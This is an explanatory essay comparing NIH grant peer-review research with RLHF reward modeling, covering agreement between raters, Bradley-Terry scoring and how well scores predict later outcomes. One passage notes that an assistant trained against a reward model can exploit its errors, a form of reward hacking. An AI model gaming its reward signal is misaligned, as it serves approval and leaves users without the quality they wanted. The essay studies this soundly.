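# What Grant Peer Review Research Implies for Training AI to Predict Evaluator Approval

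## How grant review and reward models turn judgments into scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on human evaluators' judgments of its output. Developers collect these judgments, fit a reward model that predicts them, and then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of a longer sequence of training stages.

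Approval here means the score, ranking or choice evaluators give when they see a piece of work. Users want downstream quality, which is how good the work turns out to be when someone carries it out, uses it or checks it. If developers train an AI to produce work that evaluators approve of, how much does downstream quality improve?

Research funders have faced a version of this problem for decades. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has allocated its grants largely through peer review since the end of the Second World War. Scientists score proposals before anyone has done the research, and other researchers have studied whether those scientists agree, what sways them and how the projects turned out.

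### One application at the NIH

The R01, the most common NIH research grant, typically funds a single project for up to five years. Each application goes to a study section, a panel of scientists active in the field. At least three of them read it closely, write critiques and give it a preliminary score for overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, guidance from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, defines impact as the likelihood that a project "will exert a powerful influence on its field", so the score is a forecast. Reviewers also score separate criteria, such as the approach and the investigators, but no formula combines these into the overall score. Each reviewer decides how to weigh them, so two reviewers can find the same strengths and weaknesses and still give different scores.

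The panel generally discusses only the half of applications with the better average preliminary scores, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The share is currently smaller, after NIH missed many review meetings during a lapse in federal funding in 2025. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps it at 30–35% in most meetings through the January 2027 funding round. Applications in the middle third are not discussed but can still be funded.

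If the panel discusses the application, the assigned reviewers may change their scores in response. Every eligible panel member then votes privately. This includes members with no assigned role, who can see the assigned reviewers' scores. NIH averages the votes, rounds the average to one decimal place and multiplies by ten. An average of 2.33, for example, becomes an overall impact score of 23.

For most R01s, NIH then converts the score into a percentile. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) defines the percentile as the percentage of all applications reviewed by a study section that scored as well as or better than the one in question, so lower is better. The comparison group is the applications that the study section reviewed at its last three meetings, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements* from NINDS, the neurological institute.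 If the panel reviewed 200 applications over that period and 24 of them, including ours, scored 23 or better, our application is at the 12th percentile. According to an older guide, NIAID's *Questions and Answers Table of Contents*, NIH converts scores because some study sections score more generously than others and because reviewers tend to give better scores over time. Undiscussed applications count in the total, so a panel cannot improve its percentiles by discussing fewer applications.

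A percentile of 12 places the application within one panel's recent intake. It carries no information about whether that intake was strong or weak.

After reviewers score the applications, other people decide which ones to fund. Programme staff at an NIH institute read the scores and critiques, weigh them against the institute's priorities and budget, and draft a funding plan. An advisory council carries out the second level of review. The University of Arizona's guide to NIH review describes the council as a mix of scientists and members of the public. The institute's director makes the final decision. Around half of the institutes and centres used to set a payline, a score or percentile cutoff within which applications were normally funded. NIH ended its reliance on paylines from the January 2026 round (NIH, 2025) and has conceded that applicants may now find it harder to judge their chances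 from scores alone (NIH, 2026).

Even under paylines, the score did not fully determine which applications were funded. Lindner and Nakamura, who both worked at NIH, examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008. Panels discussed 48% of them, and institutes funded 17.4%. Institutes funded about 95% of applications in the top ten percentiles but only 57% of those between the 15th and 20th, and about 15% of all awards went to applications that would not have been funded in strict score order. Institutes also negotiated with applicants before making awards, so funded projects had smaller budgets and shorter durations than the proposals that panels had scored.

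### One pair of AI answers

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to insulate an old house. A language model writes two answers, A and B. An evaluator reads both and picks A. The record of that choice doesn't include the evaluator's reason or how much better A seemed.

A single choice is of little use, so developers collect many. To train InstructGPT, whose method later systems followed, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

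To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B at

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that evaluators will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same prediction. The predicted rate is 50% for a gap of 0, about 88% for a gap of 2, and about 95% for a gap of 3.

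The reward model is usually a language model altered to read a prompt and an answer and output one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the evaluator picked. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the model gives A a 73% probability of being picked, so the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picks A and 1.31 if the evaluator picks B. Training also pushes harder on the gap between the scores when the evaluator picks B, because the push is proportional to 1 minus the probability given to the picked answer, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. If 73 of 100 evaluators prefer A, the pushes in the two directions balance at a gap of about 1.

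The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose A, which can differ greatly from how much better A is. Suppose B contains a mistake that would trap damp in the walls, and only one evaluator in ten spots it. If those who spot it choose A and the rest split evenly, 55% choose A and the gap is 0.2. If 95% of evaluators choose A for its tidier layout, the gap is nearly 3. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the reward as standing for whatever aspects of a response the annotators were using, and calls the reward model a proxy learned from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device". Like a percentile, a reward places an item relative to others. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no particular value marks an answer as good.

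The last step uses the reward model to train a second model, the assistant. The assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards the kinds of answer that scored well. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human labels. They also subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the assistant's wording drifted from the starting model's, to limit how much the assistant could exploit the reward model's errors.

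The two procedures differ most in how the score is used. At NIH it goes to staff, who can read the critiques, pass over a well-scored application or ask for changes. In RLHF, scores are used to adjust the assistant directly, many thousands of times, and people see the results only when developers evaluate the trained assistant. Companies now use other signals too. Some preference labels come from AI systems instead of people, and Lambert describes a separate stage that rewards answers a program can verify, as in mathematics. Preference training still covers much of what a program can't verify.

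Grant review and reward modeling are comparable because both use an early judgment as a proxy for quality that may show only later. An NIH reviewer scores a project's likely influence on its field years before the project has produced anything. The evaluator who picks an insulation plan never sees the house after a wet winter. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. They asked instead about features that labelers could see in the text, such as violent content. The comparison with grant review is strongest for plans and advice, and weaker for answers that an evaluator can check immediately.

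### Reliability and validity

Suppose a clinic wants to rank its patients by body weight and weighs each of them in outdoor clothes on several cheap scales. One patient weighs 70 kg and wears 4 kg of winter coat and boots. Another weighs 72 kg and wears 1 kg of summer clothing. The scales show about 74 kg for the first patient and 73 kg for the second, so all of them wrongly rank the first as heavier.

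Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different evaluators give the same items similar relative scores. A measurement is valid if it captures what its user wants to know, so validity depends on the purpose. For example, scales that give the same people similar relative readings are reliable, and those readings are valid for checking the load on a lift but not necessarily for other purposes. When scores are given in advance, their predictive validity is how well they predict downstream quality.

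One can write the score that evaluator i gives to item j as

$$s_{ij} = q_j + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where q is the item's quality, b is shared bias and e is idiosyncratic noise. Idiosyncratic noise is variation peculiar to one evaluator judging one item, like the jitter of a single cheap scale. Averaging over independent evaluators reduces it in proportion to the square root of their number, so if each scale is typically off by 600 grams, the average of four is typically off by 300. Shared bias is a response to something other than quality that evaluators have in common, like the coats. It stays the same size however many readings the clinic averages. Worse, a statistic of agreement counts it as a success, since the coats differ from patient to patient and all the scales register them.

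Panel members who vote after seeing the assigned reviewers' scores do not supply 21 independent readings of an application. Similarly, the 36 pairs from one labeler's ranking are not 36 independent opinions. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together as if they were unrelated, their reward model overfitted, learning the peculiarities of its training data and performing worse on new cases.

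Random error in scores is most likely to misorder applications that are close in quality. NIH calls its own scores "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". Its 2026 proposal, open for comment until October 13, would keep the voting but withhold the final scores and percentiles. Applicants and institute staff would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or not discussed. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that scores that may fail to distinguish two closely ranked applications can still mark a real difference between one near the top of a group and one near the bottom. Both positions concern how finely the votes can distinguish applications. Neither addresses validity, because three broad categories built from the same votes would keep any bias the voters share.

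Testing validity requires outcomes, which usually exist only for the work that someone selected. This causes restriction of range, where a correlation weakens because researchers can observe only items with similar, usually high, scores. Lindner and Nakamura give the example of a screening test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed for trainee pilots. Test scores correlated with success in training at 0.64, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants who scored best. NIH grants have the same problem, since 97% of the funded applications in Lindner and Nakamura's data scored at the 30th percentile or better. A weak correlation among funded projects therefore does not show whether reviewers can tell strong proposals from poor ones. An AI developer who follows up only the answers that a reward model ranked highest will face the same ambiguity.

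## Measuring how far evaluators agree and how many are needed

The usual measure of inter-rater reliability for scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. Suppose many reviewers score many proposals. Let τ² be the variance between proposals, which reflects how widely their long-run average scores differ. Let σ² be the variance among different reviewers' scores of the same proposal. The ICC for one review is

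$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the ICC, r, is 0.25, a quarter of the variation in scores comes from the proposals, and the rest comes from who reviewed them and how those reviewers happened to judge. The ICC is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores, so when it is zero, one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's.

Funders rarely rely on one review. Averaging k independent reviews leaves τ² unchanged and divides σ² by k, so the ICC for the mean score is

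$$r_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The right-hand form is the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.23, a typical value for grant review, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.47. Ten reviewers give 0.749 and eleven give 0.77, so a funder that wants at least 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, needs eleven. The gains shrink quickly, from 0.24 when going from one reviewer to three to about 0.03 when going from eleven to thirteen.

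Shared bias, like the coats in the clinic example, counts towards τ² and so raises the ICC.

### Agreement on NIH applications

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, re-created NIH review with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement in the scores or the written critiques. The estimated ICC was zero, and the upper bound of its 95% confidence interval was 0.14. One of the researchers told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that scores differed partly because reviewers converted the same number of weaknesses into different scores, though each reviewer was consistent.

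A strong statistical objection is that the applications covered a restricted range of quality. NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision, although the reviewers saw the rejected versions of those nine. The restricted range makes τ² small, so the ICC falls towards zero even if the same reviewers could easily tell a strong application from a poor one.

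Data from the full range of applications support this reply. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, cite a reanalysis of complete sets of applications from two sources, one of them NIH. The ICCs for mean scores were 0.61 and 0.64. With three reviewers per application, a mean-score ICC of 0.61 corresponds to an ICC of about 0.34 for a single review. When the analysts kept only the best-scoring two thirds of the NIH applications, their standard estimate dropped to zero.

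A larger experiment falls in between. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists score 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 scientists scoring each one. Half of the proposals were first versions that NIH had turned down. The team estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Both figures imply an ICC of about 0.08 for one review. Every project in this sample also eventually won funding, so the sample still excluded the weakest proposals NIH receives.

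These results are compatible because reviewers can separate strong applications from weak ones moderately well but are poor at ranking the strong ones, and most funding decisions are between strong applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern at another review organisation. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

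Even so, a zero ICC among strong applications doesn't show that reviewers can't rank them. NIH asks reviewers to use a scale that covers every application it receives, and reviewers might make finer distinctions if they compared strong applications directly. AI labelers do make direct comparisons, but often between two answers from the same model. When those answers are close in quality, agreement is likely to be low for the same reason it is among the strongest applications.

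### Funders in Norway and Austria

The largest study of why grant reviewers disagree is *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). It collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications, covering full rounds of submissions to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. Reviewers scored each application from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). The team published its predictions and methods before analysing the data. The main analysis used 89,284 reviews after exclusions, mostly of applications with fewer than two comparable reviews.

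*Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) provides a comparison from the Austrian Science Fund, based on 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals. The table compares the five funders. The last figure for Austria comes from applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the published ICC.

| Funder | Reviews per application | ICC, one review | ICC, mean score | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
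|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4.68 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.48 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Norwegian Research Council | 3.48 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.58 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 2.82 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 9 |

None of the five comes close to having enough reviewers for 0.75.

Foundation Dam has the lowest ICC, yet its reviewers agreed most closely in absolute terms. On average, they scored 0.54 points from an application's mean, compared with 1.00 at the Kavli Trust. Foundation Dam's scores also had the narrowest spread. A low ICC can therefore come from reviewers who disagree or from items of similar quality, so anyone who reports an ICC should also report how widely the scores vary.

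In Austria, the humanities had the highest single-review ICC of any field, at 0.32, against 0.18 in the biosciences. In Norway, humanities reviewers disagreed the most, but Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement as distance from the application's mean score. The ICC also depends on how much proposals differ from one another, so it can be high even when reviewers' scores for the same proposal vary widely. Austrian humanities proposals varied more than twice as much as those in the natural sciences, which helps explain the apparent contradiction. Differences in how the funders run their reviews may also contribute.

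The Norwegian data suggest that finding unusually harsh or generous reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in how far reviews fell from their application's mean score. Differences between applications accounted for 24.1%, and 55.2% remained after the model had allowed for reviewer, application, programme and funder. A more direct check showed that rescaling each reviewer's scores to remove personal leniency or strictness would cut average disagreement by only about 1.5%.

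Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular applications. Hesselberg and colleagues borrow two terms for this from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Pattern noise is a reviewer's lasting reaction to certain kinds of application, such as being tougher than colleagues on quantitative proposals. Occasion noise is the variation in a reviewer's judgment of the same application from one day to another. Separating the two requires reviewers to score the same application twice.

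Expert reviews showed about 15% more disagreement than reviews by general panel members, although the researchers had predicted less. Specialists may notice more of the issues that informed people disagree about, or they may receive the most complex applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* likewise found slightly larger score differences between pairs of reviewers with more expertise. In-depth reviews, however, showed 6% less disagreement. An AI developer who hires experts to label answers may therefore see agreement fall, and that alone is not evidence of worse labels.

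### From ICCs to choices between two AI answers

Reward models usually learn from choices between two answers, so it helps to convert the ICC into a rate of pairwise agreement. Take two proposals, X and Y, and two reviewers who score both. Each reviewer prefers X if the difference between their two scores favours X. If the scores are normally distributed, the two reviewers' differences have a correlation of r, and the probability that both point the same way is

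$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

With an ICC of 0.23, two reviewers would agree on which of two items is better about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Norwegian range of 0.18 to 0.29 gives 56% to 59%, and the 0.34 for NIH's full range gives 61%. The true rates may be slightly higher, because a reviewer's general leniency cancels out when they compare two items.

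The formula also works for averages. Suppose two separate groups each have enough reviewers for a mean-score ICC of 0.75, which counts as "good" reliability. They would order a random pair of proposals the same way only about 77% of the time.

Evaluator agreement in some recent AI data is very similar to that in grant review. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people compare AI-written arguments for persuasiveness, and two people agreed 56.0% of the time. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI advice to managers. The average correlation between two experts was 0.158, which the formula converts to about 55% agreement.

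Other tasks produce much more agreement. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people judge each of 400 pairs of AI dialogues about dementia care. They reached a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had two people judge a narrower question, whether an AI response broke a specific rule. They gave the same yes-or-no answer 88.9% of the time, for a kappa of 0.76. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 AI responses, and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. If that figure is treated as an ICC, the variance between responses was about 29 times the variance between people scoring the same response. Such high agreement is much easier to reach when the items differ greatly or the instructions leave little to judgment.

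Agreement can depend on the question evaluators are asked, even when the evaluators and the material stay the same. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged 60 AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far the reply soothed the user, 0.69 on whether it offered another way to see the situation, and 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. A single overall figure would hide the low agreement on endorsement, and a reward model that rewards endorsement could do harm.

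There is therefore no single rate of agreement for AI feedback, and the 57% from grant review should not be used as one. Developers need to measure agreement for each question and each type of answer, using a modest sample that several people label independently. The rest of the training data may need only one label per pair, because training a reward model on thousands of similar pairs averages out some of the noise in individual labels. A funder deciding on one application can't average across similar cases in this way.

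Many developers now compare AI judges with human evaluators. A judge can wrongly look better than people if its correlation with the evaluators' average score is compared with the correlation between individual evaluators. An average contains less noise than one person's score, so almost anyone agrees more with an average than with another individual. If the 16 management experts correlate with each other at 0.158, a typical expert should correlate with the mean of the other 15 at about 0.34. An AI judge that correlated with the experts' mean at 0.34 would be doing as well as a typical expert, but would appear to be doing twice as well if its score were compared with 0.158.

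*STATe-of-Thoughts* includes a fairer test. The AI judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. The researchers then removed one person at a time and checked whether the judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as that person did. It did in 84.1% of comparisons, which is good evidence that the judge can predict what people find persuasive.

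### Asking the same person twice

Evaluators who change their minds when they see the same item again limit how well any model can predict them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to choose between two AI answers to their own past questions. Ten of them repeated their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

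Someone who picks A over B with probability 0.8 each time they see the pair will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A reward model that always predicted this person's more likely choice would still match only 80% of their choices. For the strong preferences, the corresponding limit is about 85%, and the study's reward model matched 72.8% of them. These limits are approximate because the sample is small and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

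The researchers trained and tested that model only on strong preferences, which left 291 pairs out of 821 judgments. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it also removes the closest calls, so the model would probably be less accurate on the full set of pairs that users see.

Schmaling and Gallo ran a similar test in which grant reviewers scored short summaries of invented NIH proposals. Two weeks later, 83 of them scored the same summaries again. Here the ICC is the share of the differences between reviewers that lasted. For the overall score, it was 0.61 for a proposal with no weaknesses and 0.00, 0.53 and 0.62 for three flawed proposals, each scored by only 26 to 30 reviewers. For three of the four proposals, more than half of the disagreement reflected a lasting difference of view, and much of the rest was occasion noise.

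Random inconsistencies in people's ratings would mostly cancel in a large dataset, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that some inconsistencies do not cancel. In PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated AI conversations, one participant saw the same exchange of greetings three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a public dataset in which people rated harmful requests, the researchers identified three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's two harm ratings differed by more than 15 points out of 100 in 29% of cases.

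People who were less consistent than the median rated content about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who assumes that inconsistency is just noise that averages out could therefore end up with a more permissive reward model.

The rating scale itself may produce part of this pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent raters are also not necessarily right about harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers are unlikely to solve the problem by screening people in advance.

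Working conditions might also bias many evaluators in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could change which answers labelers reward. They propose tests but have not yet measured the effect. If they are right, checks of agreement between labelers on the same shift could miss it.

### Why panel discussion can mislead

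Many organisations respond to disagreement by having evaluators discuss their assessments. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) had 42 experienced reviewers on four mock NIH panels score overlapping sets drawn from 25 applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Average alpha within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 in the final scores, but between panels it fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

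Agreement between panels may have fallen partly because panels gave final scores only to the better half of their applications, which narrowed the range of scores. But the researchers also compared scores before and after discussion for the 12 applications that at least two panels had discussed. The average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points on the nine-point scale (p = 0.051). The increase is uncertain with so few applications, but there is no sign that discussion brought the panels' scores closer together.

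One application, which the researchers called Molloy, shows how panels' scores can diverge. In two panels, the assigned reviewers began with the same average score of 3 on NIH's scale, where lower is better. After discussion in the first panel, all three announced a 4. The chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious concerns, and all three changed to 5. That panel's final score was 50, while the other panel's was a much better 30.

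Discussion reduces the idiosyncratic noise e in the earlier score equation but can add an error that the whole panel shares. Within the panel, this error looks like a real difference between applications and raises the ICC, but a second panel will have a different error. The Spearman–Brown formula therefore does not apply to a panel's final scores, because it assumes independent reviews.

Discussion can also improve judgments, for instance when the one evaluator in ten who spots the damp problem in an insulation plan tells the others. Higher agreement afterwards doesn't show whether the group has learned of a real flaw or followed its most confident member. For this reason, Hesselberg and colleagues recommend estimating reliability from independent reviews. The best test of a panel is to send the same applications to a second panel, but they consider this too expensive for most funders. *Peer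 Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union fellowships, notes that earlier studies of larger panels found less disagreement after discussion but no improvement in the reliability of the final score.

AI developers can run this test much more cheaply. They can record each labeler's choice before any discussion, then have two separate groups discuss the same answers. If agreement rises within the groups but not between them, each group is learning its own habits from the discussion. Shared training material needs a further check, since two groups given the same misleading guideline will agree.

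### When disagreement is useful

Reviewers can agree closely because they use the same shortcut. In the experiment by Forscher and colleagues, reviewers agreed most on the quality of the investigator. The researchers suggest that reviewers may have counted publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently but may be a poor measure of the proposed work. Reviewers agreed least on the project's significance, and scoring it with a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. A funder that cared only about agreement would give more weight to the investigator's record and less to the importance of the research.

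Disagreement is informative when each person's view is stable and the difference has a reason. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one labeler may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently. Adding more labelers would give a more precise average of answers to two different questions, so it is better to ask the questions separately. If labelers understand the question the same way but want different things from an assistant, a single average will still serve some of them badly.

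Automatic data cleaning can remove evidence of real disagreement between evaluators. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag probable labeling errors in five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, three datasets whose labels come from human judgments. A flagged label may be a mistake, or it may accurately record a minority view. Asking the same people to repeat some of the flagged comparisons would help distinguish the two.

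A minority of labelers may also know more than the rest, and a larger sample would only outvote them. Developers can catch such cases by asking for reasons when labelers disagree strongly and sending those answers to someone who can check them.

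## Testing approval against later results

Evaluators can agree closely and still be wrong about how a project will turn out. To measure predictive validity, researchers compare the results of finished projects with the scores reviewers gave beforehand. In grant research, these results are usually publications and their citations, and sometimes patents.

### Scores and citations at the NIH

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a comparison of this kind, covering 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years of approval, and the citations those publications had received by the end of 2013. The median grant led to 116 citations, but the average was 291 because a few grants led to thousands.

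Percentile scores among these grants had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The table shows how much lower output was, on average, when a grant's score was one standard deviation worse.

| What the comparison holds constant | Fewer citations | Fewer publications |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Study section, year and NIH institute | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 15.2% | 7.4% |
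| Also experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 14.8% | 7.3% |

The second row compares grants that the same study section reviewed in the same year, because older grants have had longer to collect citations and citation rates differ between fields. The third row adds information a reviewer could have read in the applicant's CV, such as recent papers, the citations those papers had already received, and how many were among the most cited of their year.

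Nearly a quarter of the link between scores and citations disappears at that step, so panels were partly rewarding past success. Controlling for prestige and experience barely changes the rest. If reviewers had simply favoured well-known universities or practised grant writers, and those applicants were cited more anyway, the link should have shrunk again in the last row. Reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals themselves. But the controls cover only what NIH and publication databases record, so a personal reputation missing from those records could still explain part of the link.

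Li and Agha also found that panels were better at spotting outstanding work than at screening out weak work. Grants with scores 10 points worse had 22.1% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year and 14% fewer patents building on their research. But grants with better scores also produced slightly more papers in the bottom half for citations.

### How the same data can show poor prediction

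A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, since NIH institutes rarely fund anything worse. Among these, a straight-line prediction from the percentile score accounted for less than 1% of the variation in output (r² = 0.0078). A more flexible statistical model did no better. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

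Fang and colleagues also split the grants into a more-cited and a less-cited half and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half, with a tie counting as 0.5. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The NIH scores gave 0.54.

Both analyses can be right. With all the controls, Li and Agha's 14.8% comes to about 43 citations for an average grant. The standard deviation of citations across grants was 574, more than 13 times as large. A difference of 43 is easy to detect in 137,215 grants but helps very little in predicting which of two grants will be cited more. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 and an r² of about 0.006, close to what Fang and colleagues found.

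The original study's wider range of scores also makes a trend easier to detect, since it includes grants beyond the 40th percentile that would have little chance of funding today. This range explains less than one might expect, because Li and Agha found the link was steepest among the best scores. An improvement from the 10th percentile to the very top was associated with 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1%, enough to double a typical grant's number, while an improvement from the 30th to the 20th was associated with only 0.0004 more.

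*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* overstates the two studies' findings when it concludes that scores carry essentially no signal between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. Fang and colleagues treated a percentile as distinct only if its grants differed significantly from those at every worse percentile, including the next one. They estimated that citations fell by 9.6 per percentile point. With about 5,000 grants at each percentile and a standard deviation of about 600 citations, the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring percentiles is about 12 citations, so even a steady decline of 9.6 per point would usually fail their test.

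### Predicting averages and predicting projects

A smaller study seems to show far better prediction. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (2014), Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues followed a biomedical programme that received 2,063 applications between 1999 and 2006 and funded 227. They adjusted citations for each paper's age and reported an r² of 0.44 between scores and citations.

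That figure describes averages. Gallo and colleagues grouped the grants that had received identical scores, which gave 21 groups of 1 to 30 grants, and compared each group's score with its average citations. Averaging removes most of the scatter among grants with the same score, and that scatter is the main obstacle to predicting how one project will do. They also compared the better-scored and worse-scored halves grant by grant. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the test result implies a correlation of only about 0.18, or an r² of 0.03, which is still higher than the NIH figure. The programme convened new panels each year to suit the applications and accepted no resubmissions, either of which might have made its scores more predictive.

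Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, found that a third of the same 227 grants had produced no publications. Half of that third had received good scores, 1.9 or better on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

Gallo and Glisson also reviewed 48 studies that compared review decisions with measures of research quality or impact. The decisions had some predictive validity in 91% of the studies that included unfunded applicants and 71% of those that did not. The higher figure is hard to interpret because the money itself may help funded applicants do better. Several NIH studies found no correlation after dividing citations by grant size, but a reanalysis without that step found a moderate one. Many of the effects were small, and several studies suggested that reviewers can separate poor proposals from better ones but cannot rank the best. *Funding the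 runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites a 105-study systematic review that considered grant review a weak predictor at best.

### Correcting for restriction of range

Lindner and Nakamura argued that studies of funded grants cannot test the validity of NIH review at all. One of their reasons was restriction of range. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be among all applicants from the correlation r among those selected:

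$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Here u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those selected. If selection halves the spread of scores, u is 2. The formula assumes that outcomes rise in a straight line with scores, that they vary equally around that line at every score, and that the funder selected applicants on the score alone.

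Their pilot-training example, where the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.18, is a useful check on the formula. If test scores are normally distributed, the top 13% of applicants have a standard deviation 0.43 times that of the whole group. Starting from 0.64, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.34 among them, so restriction of range explains about two thirds of the fall. The rest may be due to sampling error, or to the outcome being pass or fail, which leaves little variation to predict once almost everyone passes. Applying the correction to the observed 0.18 would give about 0.39, well below the true 0.64.

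For NIH grants, an r² of 0.0078 is a correlation of about 0.09. If the merit that reviewers perceive is normally distributed and the funded grants are the top fifth, u is about 2.1 and the corrected correlation is about 0.19. The pairwise formula given earlier for reviewer agreement then gives about a 56% chance that the better-scored of two random applications would be cited more, compared with 53% for two grants within the top fifth.

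The corrected correlation depends heavily on the assumptions. If citations instead fell by the same amount with every percentile point from 0 to 100, u would be about 5 and the corrected correlation about 0.4. Li and Agha's results are evidence against this assumption, because the link between scores and citations was much flatter beyond the best scores. Neither calculation can replace outcomes from the applications that NIH rejected.

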